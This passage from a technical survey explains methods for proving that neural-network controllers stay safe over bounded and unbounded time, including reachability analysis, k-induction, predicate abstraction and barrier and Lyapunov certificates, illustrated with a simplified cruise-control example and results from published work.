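Frequent decisions also make verification harder. The competition's cart-pole controller acts 50 times a second, so its ten-second horizon covers 500 decisions. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the starting set's original volume.

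The verdicts hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but faster computation did not settle the open cases, which suggests that precision is the main obstacle.

### Training for a verified number of steps

If a controller's behaviour affects how fast the error grows, training can take the verifier into account. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) does this by including the computed bounds on the reachable states in the training loss, so gradient descent also tightens the bounds. As the horizon grows, the procedure stores the regions that violate safety or nearly do, so that later training does not undo earlier progress.

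Unrolling many steps would exceed the memory of a graphics processor, so the method computes bounds up to an intermediate step and uses them as the starting region for the next segment. This discards some of the links between variables, but training can compensate by tightening the bounds at these intermediate steps. When one controller could not cover every starting state, the procedure trained more controllers for the remaining regions and used the starting state to select which one to run.

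| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in space | 12 | 15 | 4 |

The last two columns count only steps for which every permitted start is provably safe. In lane following, one earlier method was verified for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region, but the remaining 0.2% limited its count to 7. That method also earned a higher reward than the new controller, 383 against 214. On the other tasks, the new controllers came closer to the best earlier rewards or exceeded them.

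None of the new controllers failed within 500 steps in tests from ten million sampled starting states. This is good evidence that they are reliable, but it doesn't prove they are safe beyond the verified horizon. The proofs also rely on a neural network that approximates the physics, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the approximation. The 2024 paper calls its guarantee clearly weaker than an invariant, but defends the choice as pragmatic because methods that train for an invariant had worked poorly beyond simple dynamics.

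Verification after training can also leave out the closed loop. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained robots to avoid rare but costly outcomes. They then used POLAR, a tool that passes Taylor models through the network, to bound every action the policy could take at a given state under sensor error. At 99.1% of the states they evaluated, all of these actions stayed within the safety margins. A rival policy had a lower average cost, 1.17 against 1.52, but passed at only 97.4% of the states, so the check detected a difference that average cost did not show. Even a pass rate of 100% would not prove safety over many steps, because the bounds on the actions are not carried through a model of the environment to the next decision, and states outside the evaluated set remain unchecked.

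### What a bounded verdict allows one to conclude

A bounded proof covers the permitted starting states for a stated number of steps. This is enough for a task that ends within that horizon, but if the controller keeps running, the proof can miss a serious fault that appears later. At ten steps a second, the flawed cruise control passes a five-second check for collisions and then crashes at 5.1 seconds. Far longer checks would still miss the crash at step 10,000 described earlier.

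The competition's cruise-control benchmark also covers five seconds. The car in front brakes suddenly from 32 m/s, and by the benchmark's equations it is still travelling at about 23 m/s when the five seconds end. The controller must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance the car behind covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which is stricter than avoiding a collision. This gap gives some reassurance about the moments just after the five seconds, but it doesn't prove that the car behind will stop in time.

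The two bounded methods also differ in how they find faults. Bounded model checking searches all trajectories up to the horizon, so it finds a violation if one exists and the solver has enough time. The sets computed by a reachability tool are not enough to establish whether a violation is real, so the competition tools look for individual bad runs, for example by random simulation. CORA then encloses the violating run in a rigorous reachability computation, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. JuliaReach started the double pendulum from the highest permitted value of each variable and confirmed a violation in 0.4 seconds. A search for bad runs would also complement the unbounded method of Bacci and colleagues, which doesn't include one.

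Reachability tools work in continuous time, so they cover the moments between decisions, which Bak and Tran's once-a-second checks leave out. But their results can depend on how they model the controller's timing. The tool immrax models the network as updating its output continuously, while the other tools hold each output fixed until the next decision. With these different timing models, immrax found a violation on a single pendulum, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the same network correct.

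Safety results can also depend on assumptions about how people respond. In the competition's version of VerticalCAS, CORA and CROWN-Reach checked ten one-second steps with a fixed rule for the pilot's acceleration. From an initial descent of 22.5 ft/s, the aircraft stayed apart if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot always chose the one that brought them closer. The safe verdict therefore applies only to the first rule, whereas the unbounded proof by Julian and Kochenderfer covered every acceleration within a range.

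Bounded tools can handle somewhat larger and more varied networks. One of the competition's controllers steers a simple model of a car and has a single hidden layer of 500 units, about four times as many as in the cruise-control agents of Bacci and colleagues. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took less than 11 seconds to prove that the car reaches its target. The tools also handle smooth activation functions, which the quadrotor's controller uses. All the competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues note that tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation, and suggest that the repeated interaction between network and environment is what makes verification difficult.

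### When a bounded computation becomes an unbounded proof

A finite computation can prove safety for all future time if the task ends in an absorbing goal, a set of states that the system cannot leave. It is then enough to prove that every trajectory reaches the goal within k steps and avoids the bad states on the way. A spacecraft that locks onto its docking port is a plausible example.

Reaching the goal safely is enough for unbounded safety only if the system then stays there. In the navigation benchmark, the robot must be inside a square after six seconds, but it may have any speed and heading. The property therefore allows it to drive out again and hit the obstacle. An unbounded proof would need a mechanism that stops the robot, or a separate proof that the controller keeps it away from the obstacle from then on.

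Reachability analysis becomes a proof for unbounded time once a newly computed set of reachable states falls inside the union of the earlier sets. Bounded model checking has no such test, but adding k-induction can extend its result to all steps.

Approximation error often prevents the sets from closing, even when they do not explode. Suppose that the controller again shrinks the half-width by 10% at each step, but that the tool now adds a constant error of 0.1:

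    new half-width = 0.9r + 0.1

From r = 0.5, the half-width grows to 0.55, then 0.595, and approaches 1 without reaching it. Each set is larger than all the earlier ones, so the test never succeeds. If the bad states began at 2, a bounded proof would still work for any horizon. From r = 1.5, the half-width shrinks to 1.45, so the test succeeds after one step.

A small starting set therefore helps a bounded proof but can hinder an unbounded one. Widening can avoid this problem if it picks a suitable larger set. The range from −1 to 1 contains the starting set, and one step maps the range into itself, since 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The range is therefore an inductive invariant, which the step-by-step computation from r = 0.5 would never have reached.

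## Proof by induction and predicate abstraction

A forward computation has to find an invariant, whereas inductive methods start with a candidate, usually the safety property, and use a solver to check whether the closed loop can violate it within a few steps. If it cannot, the proof is complete, even if the reachable sets would have kept growing forever in a forward computation.

### The base case and the step

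To prove by k-induction that a property P always holds, one checks two statements:

    base case:  on every trajectory from a permitted start, the first k states satisfy P
    step:       whenever k consecutive states satisfy P, the next state satisfies P too

The base case covers the first k states, and applying the step repeatedly covers every later state. With k = 1 and P as the candidate set, the base case and the step are the conditions that define an inductive invariant.

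The base case is ordinary bounded model checking. The inductive step uses the same unrolled constraints, but its first state may be any state, and every state except the last must satisfy P. A solution is a run of k safe states followed by one that violates P. It does not prove the system unsafe, because the run may begin in a state that the system never reaches. Raising k rules out some such runs but makes the query larger.

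For the simplified cruise control, let P be d > 0. At a gap of 0.10 m and a closing speed of 8.0 m/s, the car brakes, covers 0.80 m and crashes, so k = 1 fails. The previous state could have been a gap of 0.91 m at 8.1 m/s, since braking from there leads to this state. Both states satisfy d > 0, so k = 2 fails as well.

Increasing k does not help either. A car that starts 175 m behind the other with zero closing speed accelerates for 14.4 seconds, brakes far too late, and crashes after more than 200 safe states. Starting further back produces even longer runs. The step query allows these starts because it does not include the 45 m limit on permitted gaps.

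### Strengthening the property

The usual remedy is to prove a stronger property, which combines P with an extra condition called a strengthening. The strengthening must hold in every initial state, exclude the false starts, and, together with P, still hold after every step. The last requirement makes a strengthening hard to find. Excluding the state (0.10, 8.0) makes (0.91, 8.1) a false start, and excluding that state then makes (1.73, 8.2) one too.

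All three states have the same margin h, −32.3 m, because braking never changes h. The condition h > 0 therefore removes the whole chain, but it is not enough by itself. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 51 m, the margin is 0.5 m, but the network accelerates and the margin drops below zero. Ruling out this state requires a limit on the speed, which depends on a limit on the gap. Continuing in this way leads to the full invariant from the first section. At each stage, somebody has to work out why the system cannot reach the latest false start and express the reason as a condition.

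The condition must also suit the solver. The margin h contains v², which a MILP solver cannot handle directly. Nine straight lines can replace it:

    d > v,   d > 2v − 1,   d > 3v − 3,   d > 4v − 6,   …,   d > 9v − 36

Between 7 and 8 m/s, for example, the strictest line has a slope of 8. Each braking step then lowers the required gap by 0.8 m, and the car covers at most 0.8 m in that step. Together with d > 0 and the limits on speed and gap, these lines satisfy the inductive step with k = 1.

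A larger k can also replace h and the nine lines if we keep the limits on speed and gap. A doomed car then has a closing speed of at most 8.9 m/s and loses 0.1 m/s per step, so it passes through at most 89 safe states before it crashes. The induction step therefore succeeds with k = 90. That query contains 90 copies of the network instead of one, which is feasible for two hidden units but probably not for 128.

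### Three controllers for computer networks

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies k-induction to trained agents with a tool called whiRL 2.0. The tool alternates between a bounded search for a violation and an induction query, and raises k by one whenever neither gives an answer. An existing neural network verifier, Marabou, solves the queries.

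Their main example is Aurora, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. For each of its last ten decisions, Aurora receives three statistics: the change in latency, the latency relative to the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of the sending rate to the arrival rate. These 30 inputs feed a single layer of 48 ReLU units. A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it.

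Because no equation predicts how the Internet will respond, whiRL 2.0 treats Aurora's inputs as a sliding window. Two consecutive inputs must agree on the nine sets of statistics they share, and the newest set may take any value the property permits. Since Aurora should recover from any situation, every state counts as an initial state, and the proof does not have to exclude unreachable starting states.

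Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. The induction query for liveness checks whether there can be k consecutive states without the good event. If there can't, the event must occur at least once in every k steps.

The first property concerns excellent conditions, with no data loss and latency close to its minimum. Earlier work had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in such conditions. The proof succeeded with k = 2 within a few seconds, so of any two consecutive decisions, at least one raises the rate. The second property requires Aurora to lower its rate eventually when conditions are poor. The proof needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. "Poor" is defined narrowly, as a sending rate at least twice the arrival rate with latency still near its minimum, so the proof does not cover a congested network with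 long delays.

The second controller, Pensieve, picks the resolution of each piece of a streamed video. Amir and colleagues proved with k = 1, in about 20 minutes, that Pensieve does not choose the highest resolution when each four-second piece takes 4 to 15 seconds to download. The proof covers only cases where all eight recent downloads took the same time, in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it leaves out connections whose speed varies. Because k = 1, the proof does not consider later states, which makes it a step-wise check as Marzari and colleagues use the term.

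The tool analysed the third controller, DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster, without using induction. It left the cluster's current load unconstrained and showed that, with a queue of identical jobs, the agent always prefers starting the second job to waiting, even when the cluster has no free capacity. The proof therefore exposed a general fault in the policy, whereas earlier work had found individual counterexamples.

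The tool can also search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user picks a behaviour and some inputs or outputs, and the tool repeatedly halves an interval to find the bound at which the behaviour becomes impossible. For Aurora, this gave a limit on how sharply the rate can fall in one step under excellent conditions. On the simplified cruise control, the same search could find that the network never accelerates above 8.8 m/s if the gap is at most 45 m, which the invariant needs. The search could not find h, because it examines single decisions without checking how a step changes the state.

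*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) uses similar thresholds to guide training. Its method adjusts the reward based on how far the current threshold is from the desired one, until the verifier proves the property. The trained agents satisfied the chosen properties on all six test tasks, while agents trained the ordinary way failed on three. Half of these properties concern single decisions, such as not pushing a fast-moving car the wrong way.

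### Training a spacecraft controller for the proof

Changing the controller can be easier than finding a better strengthening. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) first tried k-induction on an existing controller that docks one spacecraft with another. For many starting regions, they found counterexamples at every k they tested. In one counterexample, the spacecraft starts less than a metre from its target and almost at rest, moves steadily away, and turns around only after many steps.

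They then trained a new controller with the proof in mind. It has 20 units in each of its two layers instead of 256 and uses ReLUs because most verifiers support them. Training began within 5 m of the target instead of 150 m. The reward measured distance as |x| + |y|, which is piecewise linear and matches the property to be proved.

The distance does not always fall, since the spacecraft may have to stop before it can turn. The property therefore requires that, after k steps, either the distance or the speed, measured in the same way, has fallen by more than a fixed amount ε. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to drop by more than ε repeatedly until it was negative, which is impossible, so the spacecraft must eventually move closer.

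Mandal and colleagues checked positions up to 25 m from the target along each axis and speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. They divided this space into 71 regions and proved the property in all of them, with values of k from 1 to 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest to verify.

This does not prove that the spacecraft will dock. It could move slightly closer and then drift away again, and Mandal and colleagues left to future work the property that would rule this out. The argument also applies the progress property repeatedly along a trajectory, which requires the spacecraft to stay within the checked space, but the queries do not test whether it does.

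Three reachability methods failed on the same task. One divided the space into cells and looked for a cycle-free route to the target, but the overapproximation kept producing cycles, even with smaller cells. In separate work, the group used learned certificates to prove that the spacecraft arrives safely.

### Agents with memory

The agents described so far choose their actions from the current input alone. A recurrent network also carries internal values from one decision to the next, so it may act differently in the same situation depending on what happened before. An invariant for such an agent has to constrain these values as well as the environment, so a recurrent layer of 32 units in effect adds 32 variables to the state.

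A small example from Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, shows why memory is difficult for step-by-step bounds. The network has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and a memory z that starts at zero and changes by the rule

    z′ = ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z )

Interval arithmetic bounds the first inner term above by 1 and the second below by 0, so the upper bound on z grows by 1 at every step. But x₂ − x₁ is never larger than x₁ + x₂, so z stays at zero. Since z = 0 is inductive, a solver that tracks how the two terms are related can prove it for all time with a single query.

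Hosseini and colleagues check properties written in linear temporal logic, which describes whole trajectories using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They write the environment, the network and its memory as linear constraints with some whole-number variables, and replace trigonometric formulas with piecewise linear approximations. Checking any property over a fixed number of steps then becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which a solver can in principle always decide. They prove that no algorithm can decide every unbounded property, and offer three methods that work in some cases.

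The simplest method checks only the first k steps. If every trajectory reaches the goal within k steps, "eventually" is true, and if any trajectory reaches a bad state within k steps, "always" is false. The second method refutes "eventually" by searching for a lasso, a trajectory that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory, without having reached the goal. The agent could then repeat this loop forever.

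The third method proves that a safety property always holds by finding an invariant, and it runs two searches for one in parallel. The first computes forward from the initial states until the fixed-point test of Bacci and colleagues succeeds. The second starts from the entire state space and computes which states the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on. If none of the states possible after t steps is bad, and no trajectory from an initial state reaches a bad state before step t, the property holds forever. The second search resembles k-induction but is weaker, because it does not assume that the preceding states were safe.

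On a cart-pole task, the property required the pole to stay within a given angle and the cart within 1 m of the centre. For an agent with two recurrent layers of 16 units, Hosseini and colleagues report proofs at all four angles they tested, each in under 12 seconds. They attribute three of these proofs to the search from the entire state space, which succeeded after a single step. This is hard to reconcile with the property, because the stated positions extend to 4.8 m from the centre and no controller can bring a cart from there to within 1 m in one step. The search may have started from a smaller region, but then the proof also has to show that the cart never leaves that region.

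For an agent with one layer of 32 units, the tool proved the strictest limit, 4.5 degrees, in 41 seconds, but it ran out of time on the limits of 6 and 18 degrees, which the 4.5-degree proof already implies. On a pendulum that must eventually reach an upright position, three of the twelve searches exceeded the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

The evidence for bounded properties is easier to assess. In a lunar-lander task, the property limited the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The comparison includes RNSVerify, which unrolls the recurrent network into a much larger ordinary one, and an earlier method by Hosseini and Lomuscio that encodes the recurrent network directly. The new method adds a first pass that computes bounds quickly. These bounds alone settle some questions. In other cases, they show that certain ReLUs are always active or always inactive, so the solver has fewer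 integer variables to handle. The times below are for a tilt limit of 6 degrees.

| Steps | RNSVerify | Earlier direct encoding | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the new method as about an order of magnitude faster than the earlier encoding. The speedup is much greater than that for the first two steps, where the bounds alone are enough. From the fourth step to the tenth, it is only about 1.3 to 4 times across all three tilt limits compared.

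They also verified teams of two and four agents that spread out over a set of landmarks, but only for bounded properties with time limits of up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with that limit.

### Grouping states by predicates

Predicate abstraction looks for an invariant among combinations of simple conditions, called predicates. Each predicate is true or false in any given state, and states that agree on every predicate form a group. The abstraction is a finite graph of these groups, with an arrow from group A to group B if the system can move from some state in A to some state in B. Because the graph is finite, a program can search all of it. Call a group initial if it contains an initial state. If no path leads from an initial group to a group containing a bad state, the system is safe for unbounded time, because the initial groups and all groups reachable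 from them together form an inductive invariant.

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann added the neural network to this construction in 2022, calling the result policy predicate abstraction. An arrow from A to B now requires a state in A where the network chooses an action that leads to B. A solver can check this with a single copy of the network, however long the agent will run. Without the network, the abstraction would allow every available action, so the car in the cruise control example could accelerate until it crashed, whichever predicates were used.

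They tested the method on problems from AI planning, to which they added unsafe conditions and actions with uncertain outcomes. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), it outperformed predicate abstraction without the policy and was more widely applicable than bounded model checking or checking states one at a time. The review also notes that the method requires the network's weights and a formal model of the task, that most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks, and that the user has to supply the predicates.

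A program can choose the predicates automatically by refinement. It starts with few predicates, searches the graph for a path to a bad group, and checks whether a real trajectory follows that path. If one does, the system is unsafe. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, so the program adds a predicate that rules out the path and searches again.

In the cruise control, the first predicate is d > 0. The solver finds that the car can pass from the safe group to the bad one in one step, for example from (0.10, 8.0). No permitted start leads to a crash that soon, so the path is spurious. A natural new predicate is d > 0.1v, which means that the gap is larger than the distance covered in the next step. The next spurious path takes two steps, and eliminating it requires d > 0.2v − 0.01, where the right-hand side is the distance covered in two steps of braking.

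With the earlier limits on speed and gap, continuing like this could take 89 rounds. The resulting lines trace the curve h = 0 exactly for all closing speeds from zero up. But the nine lines from the strengthened property would have been enough, so a program that generalises well from each counterexample can finish much sooner. The number of predicates matters because each one can double the number of groups. In two dimensions the growth is modest, since ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns can occur. With more state variables, many more of the patterns can occur.

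The 2026 probabilistic version by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, described earlier, automates this refinement for whole-number states. The simplified cruise control has such states if the starting gap is a whole number of centimetres, because each step shortens the gap by as many centimetres as the speed in tenths of a metre per second. About 414,000 states then have gaps up to 45 m and speeds in the required range, few enough to check individually. Grouping states becomes worthwhile when further variables create more states than a computer can enumerate.

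## Barrier certificates

Predicate abstraction assembles an invariant from many simple conditions. A barrier certificate expresses the invariant through a single function B, which assigns a number to every state. For a system that moves in discrete steps, B must meet three conditions:

    start:  B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x
    bad:    B(x) > 0 for every bad state x
    step:   if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every state x′ that can follow x

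The start and step conditions make the states with B ≤ 0 an inductive invariant, and the bad condition keeps bad states out of it, so the system is safe for all time. If the model includes disturbances from a fixed set, the step condition has to hold for each of them. (Certificates for random noise usually bound a probability instead.)

Control theorists often work in continuous time, where B cannot change from negative to positive without passing through zero. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the step condition with a requirement that B is falling wherever it equals zero. This requirement is not enough in discrete time, because B can jump from negative to positive in a single step without ever equaling zero.

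### The stopping distance as a certificate

For the simplified cruise control, the margin h with its sign reversed is a barrier function wherever the closing speed v is positive:

    B = v(v + 0.1)/2 − d

The calculations for h in the first section apply to B with the sign reversed. B is at most −7.6 at the start, and no step raises it above zero at speeds up to 9.7 m/s. In a crash, d is zero or less and v is positive, so B is positive.

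At speeds of 0 and −0.1 m/s, the term v(v + 0.1)/2 is zero, so B is zero rather than positive when the gap is zero. Adding 0.01 to B fixes this, and all three conditions then hold for speeds from −0.2 to 8.9 m/s.

As in the inductive proof, B works only together with the limits on speed and gap. One can build such limits into the certificate by taking a maximum. For example, the maximum of B and v − 8.9 is at most zero only if both expressions are.

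### Proving that the agent also arrives

A barrier certificate does not rule out an agent that stands still forever. To prove that an agent reaches a goal, one needs a quantity that keeps falling until it gets there, an idea that goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work on stability in 1892. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine this idea with a barrier. Their function V must satisfy, for some α > β and ε > 0:

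    start:     V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x
    bad:       V(x) ≥ α for every bad state x
    progress:  if V(x) ≤ β and x is not in the goal, then V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε

Until the system reaches the goal, V only falls, so it stays at or below β and the system avoids the bad states. If V has a lowest value m, it cannot keep falling by ε at each step forever, so the system must reach the goal within (β − m)/ε steps.

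Suppose the goal of the cruise control is a gap of at most 2 m. While the gap is larger, the network brakes only at speeds above 0.2 m/s, so the speed never drops below 0.2 m/s and the gap shrinks by at least 2 cm per step. Let V equal d in the states where B ≤ 0 and v lies between 0.2 and 8.9, and let V equal 100 everywhere else. V meets all three conditions with β = 45, α = 100 and ε = 0.02, so the car reaches this goal within 2,150 steps.

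The conditions do not restrict what the system does after it reaches the goal. Unbounded safety therefore also requires either a goal that the system cannot leave or a barrier that still applies there, as B does for the car.

A classical Lyapunov function V is zero at one resting point and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every trajectory, which proves that the system settles at that point. V can also provide a barrier if some level ρ separates the initial states from the bad ones. V − ρ then meets the start and bad conditions, and the step condition holds because V decreases.

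### The learn-and-check loop

Few systems have a formula as convenient as the stopping distance, so recent methods train a second neural network to serve as B. They repeat four operations:

1. Sample initial states, bad states and other states from the region of interest.
2. Train B until it meets the conditions at every sample. The loss penalises positive values at initial states, negative values at bad states, and steps that carry B across zero.
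3. Ask a verifier for any state in the whole region that violates a condition.
4. If the verifier finds one, add it to the samples and train again. If the verifier proves that there is none, B is a certificate.

Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Training does not have to be reliable, because the guarantee depends only on the final check. Mandal and colleagues also add several points near each counterexample, so that training corrects the network in the surrounding area as well as at the counterexample itself.

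Suppose training on the cruise control produces the candidate B = 4.5v − d. It meets the start and bad conditions for positive speeds. But at a gap of 36 m and a speed of 8 m/s, B is zero, and when the car brakes, B rises to 0.35. The verifier returns this state as a counterexample, and training has to curve the boundary B = 0, which is a straight line for this candidate.

Zhao and colleagues trained the controller and the barrier together. In their running example, a car moving at constant speed has to follow a straight path. The controller had 5 hidden units and the barrier had 10. They trained both on a grid of 65,536 states, without simulated trajectories, and then checked the result with a solver. Mandal and colleagues describe an earlier method, Neural Lyapunov Control (2019), that learned a controller and a Lyapunov function in a similar loop. Changing the controller makes a certificate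 easier to find, but the proof then covers the new controller instead of the user's original one. Zhao and colleagues also found that their controllers usually respected the safety constraints but could perform poorly in other ways, such as stability.

### What the verifier has to encode

A violation of the step condition is a state x with

    B(x) ≤ 0   and   B(f(x, π(x))) > 0

where π is the controller. The verifier has to encode B, the controller, the dynamics, and then B again for the next state. In the spacecraft experiments of Mandal and colleagues, the controller has 40 hidden units and the certificate has 60, so this query contains 160 ReLUs. Unlike in bounded model checking, that number does not grow with the length of the run.

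The query must cover every state where B ≤ 0, including states that the system never visits. It also combines the approximation errors of four components. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the widely used verifier α,β-CROWN handles such queries. The verifier treats the whole chain of components as one computation and applies linear relaxation with branch and bound to all of it, including sines and products. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes still multiplies with each added state variable.

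The verifier accepts only box-shaped regions, whereas the set B ≤ 0 usually has a curved boundary. The verifier therefore checks whether every state in a surrounding box satisfies "B(x) > 0 or B(x′) ≤ 0". It must also check that no step from the set B ≤ 0 leaves the box, since it has not checked B outside the box. In continuous time, the verifier needs the rate of change of B, so it must also bound the network's gradient.

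### Why a failed search proves nothing

The loop can fail because training stalls or because the verifier runs out of time, in which case α,β-CROWN returns "unknown". Even a genuine counterexample rules out only the candidate certificate and does not show that the agent is unsafe. For example, the state that ruled out 4.5v − d is harmless, since a car closing at 8 m/s with 36 m left can stop with 3.6 m to spare.

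No linear function can certify the cruise control. Up to scaling, a linear candidate that meets the start and bad conditions has the form B = cv + e − d. The start condition requires 8c + e ≤ 40, so at 8 m/s, B is zero at some gap of at most 40 m, where the network brakes. Braking changes B by 0.1(v − c), so c must be at least 8. Then c + e ≤ 40 − 7c ≤ −16. But c + e is the value of B in a crash at 1 m/s, where the bad condition requires B to be positive.

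A search restricted to linear functions would fail forever on this safe car. Eight ReLUs are enough to fix this:

    B = v + ReLU(v − 1) + ReLU(v − 2) + … + ReLU(v − 8) − d

This function follows the nine straight lines from the inductive proof and meets the three conditions for positive speeds within the same limits. But when a search fails on a real agent, nobody knows whether a slightly larger network would have succeeded.

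### Certificates for a docking spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues applied the loop to the docking task that their k-induction and reachability methods had not been able to solve. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity, and the controller sets two thrust forces. The spacecraft must reach a square 0.7 m wide around its target while keeping its speed below a limit that rises with distance from the target. The researchers replaced this curved limit with linear inequalities that the verifier, Marabou, could handle.

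Ordinary reinforcement learning did not reliably produce safe controllers. In 4,000 simulated runs, a controller with two layers of 16 units always docked but stayed safe in only 30% of runs. With 32 units per layer, it stayed safe in 5% of runs, and with 64, in 100%. For the proofs, Mandal and colleagues used a controller with two layers of 20 units and a certificate with two layers of 30, and retrained both networks in the loop.

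The first improvement, filtering, sets the certificate's value V in advance for states where the correct answer is obvious. V is −10 in every goal state and 1.2 in every bad state. Since β is 1, the bad condition then holds automatically, and any step into the goal counts as progress. The network only has to learn V for the remaining states.

They tried five starting squares, from 1 to 5 m on either side of the target, with five runs each and a limit of 12 hours per run. Without filtering, only one of the 25 runs succeeded, on the smallest square. With filtering, the loop produced certificates for squares up to 3 m.

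For larger squares, they composed several certificates. A first controller brings the spacecraft from a small square to the target. A second starts from a larger square and only has to reach the region that the first certificate has proved safe, where the first controller takes over. Further pairs of controllers and certificates extend the chain to larger squares. Of the earlier certificates, each new query needs only the most recent, which defines its goal.

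| Starting square | Certificates in the chain | Successful runs of the last stage | Fastest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 m | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.2 h |
| ±3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 h |
| ±4 m | 1 | 0 of 5 | – |
| ±4 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.6 h |
| ±7 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.5 h |
| ±11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 h |

At ±3 m, three runs failed but two others with the same settings succeeded, so little can be concluded from a failed run. The longer chains in the table all build on one of the two successful runs.

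The total times are uncertain. Mandal and colleagues say that the five-stage chain took a little over nine hours, adding 12,919 seconds for the earlier stages to 20,641 for the last. But 12,919 seconds is the time listed for the fourth stage, and each stage's listed time is longer than the one before. The listed times are therefore probably cumulative, which gives the 5.7 hours in the table. If they are not, the total is 14.7 hours. Both totals count only the fastest of the five runs at each stage.

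The proof of arrival also gives only a loose bound on how long arrival takes. With the chosen ε of 10⁻⁷, V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, although the simulated spacecraft typically docked in about 50 steps. The 11 m is still far short of the 150 m in the original task.

### Value functions as candidates

Reinforcement learning often produces a function that could serve as a candidate without a separate search. A value function estimates the total reward that an agent will collect from a given state, with rewards counting less the later they arrive. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give the agent one point per safe step and end the episode at the first violation. If each step reduces the weight of a reward by a factor γ, a state from which the agent can stay safe forever has an optimal value of

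    1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

A state from which the agent can stay safe forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99. A state from which a violation within H steps is unavoidable is worth at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ), or 9.6 for H = 10. Any threshold R between these two values separates the two kinds of state, so R − V is a barrier function for an agent that always takes the best action.

The threshold R depends on how long a doomed state can last. Tan and colleagues used R = 50 for balancing a pole on a cart. In the simplified cruise control, a doomed car can drive for up to 89 steps before it crashes, which gives a value of about 59. A threshold of 50 would therefore classify some doomed cars as safe.

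A learned value function only approximates the optimal one. For H = 10 and a suitable threshold, errors of up to about 45 points are harmless, but the error must stay within that limit in every state. Tan and colleagues used sampling to estimate how often their learned functions met a version of the barrier conditions that also limits how fast the margin may shrink. An agent with an ordinary network scored 493 points out of 500, but its value function met the conditions in only 48% of the sampled states. When they restricted the network's output to the possible range of values, the agent scored 500 and the share rose to 75%. A high reward is therefore poor evidence that a certificate is valid, and a proof would still need the verifier.

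### Larger systems and faster checks

Much of the recent progress concerns Lyapunov functions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) cuts the state space along the surfaces where the certificate's ReLUs switch, so that the certificate V is linear within each piece. Because V's gradient is constant there, the verifier only has to bound the dynamics, rather than the certificate and the dynamics together. It can check that V is positive by evaluating V only at the corners of each piece.

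The table compares this method with α,β-CROWN on the same finished certificates. Yarbrough and colleagues ran their method on a 64-core processor and α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor.

| System | State variables | Controller | Certificate | Training and checking | Final check | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 | 2 layers of 8 | 11 s | 6.5 s | 14.7 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | 3 layers of 14 | 3,194 s | 143 s | over 1 h |
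| Epidemic, 6 places | 6 | None | 3 layers of 8 | 8.3 s | 3.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Epidemic, 10 places | 10 | None | 3 layers of 8 | 77 s | about 3 s | over 1 h |

The arm took about 40 times as long as the largest epidemic model, although it has fewer than half as many variables. Its certificate had 3,010 pieces, compared with 107 for the epidemic model, and its dynamics include a neural network with 256 hidden units. The number of variables alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a certificate is co-NP-complete, so any method probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

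Cutting the space into pieces also helps training. On an early candidate for another system, all three verifiers in the comparison found a first counterexample in about two seconds. The piece-by-piece method found another 220 in the next nine seconds, one for each faulty piece.

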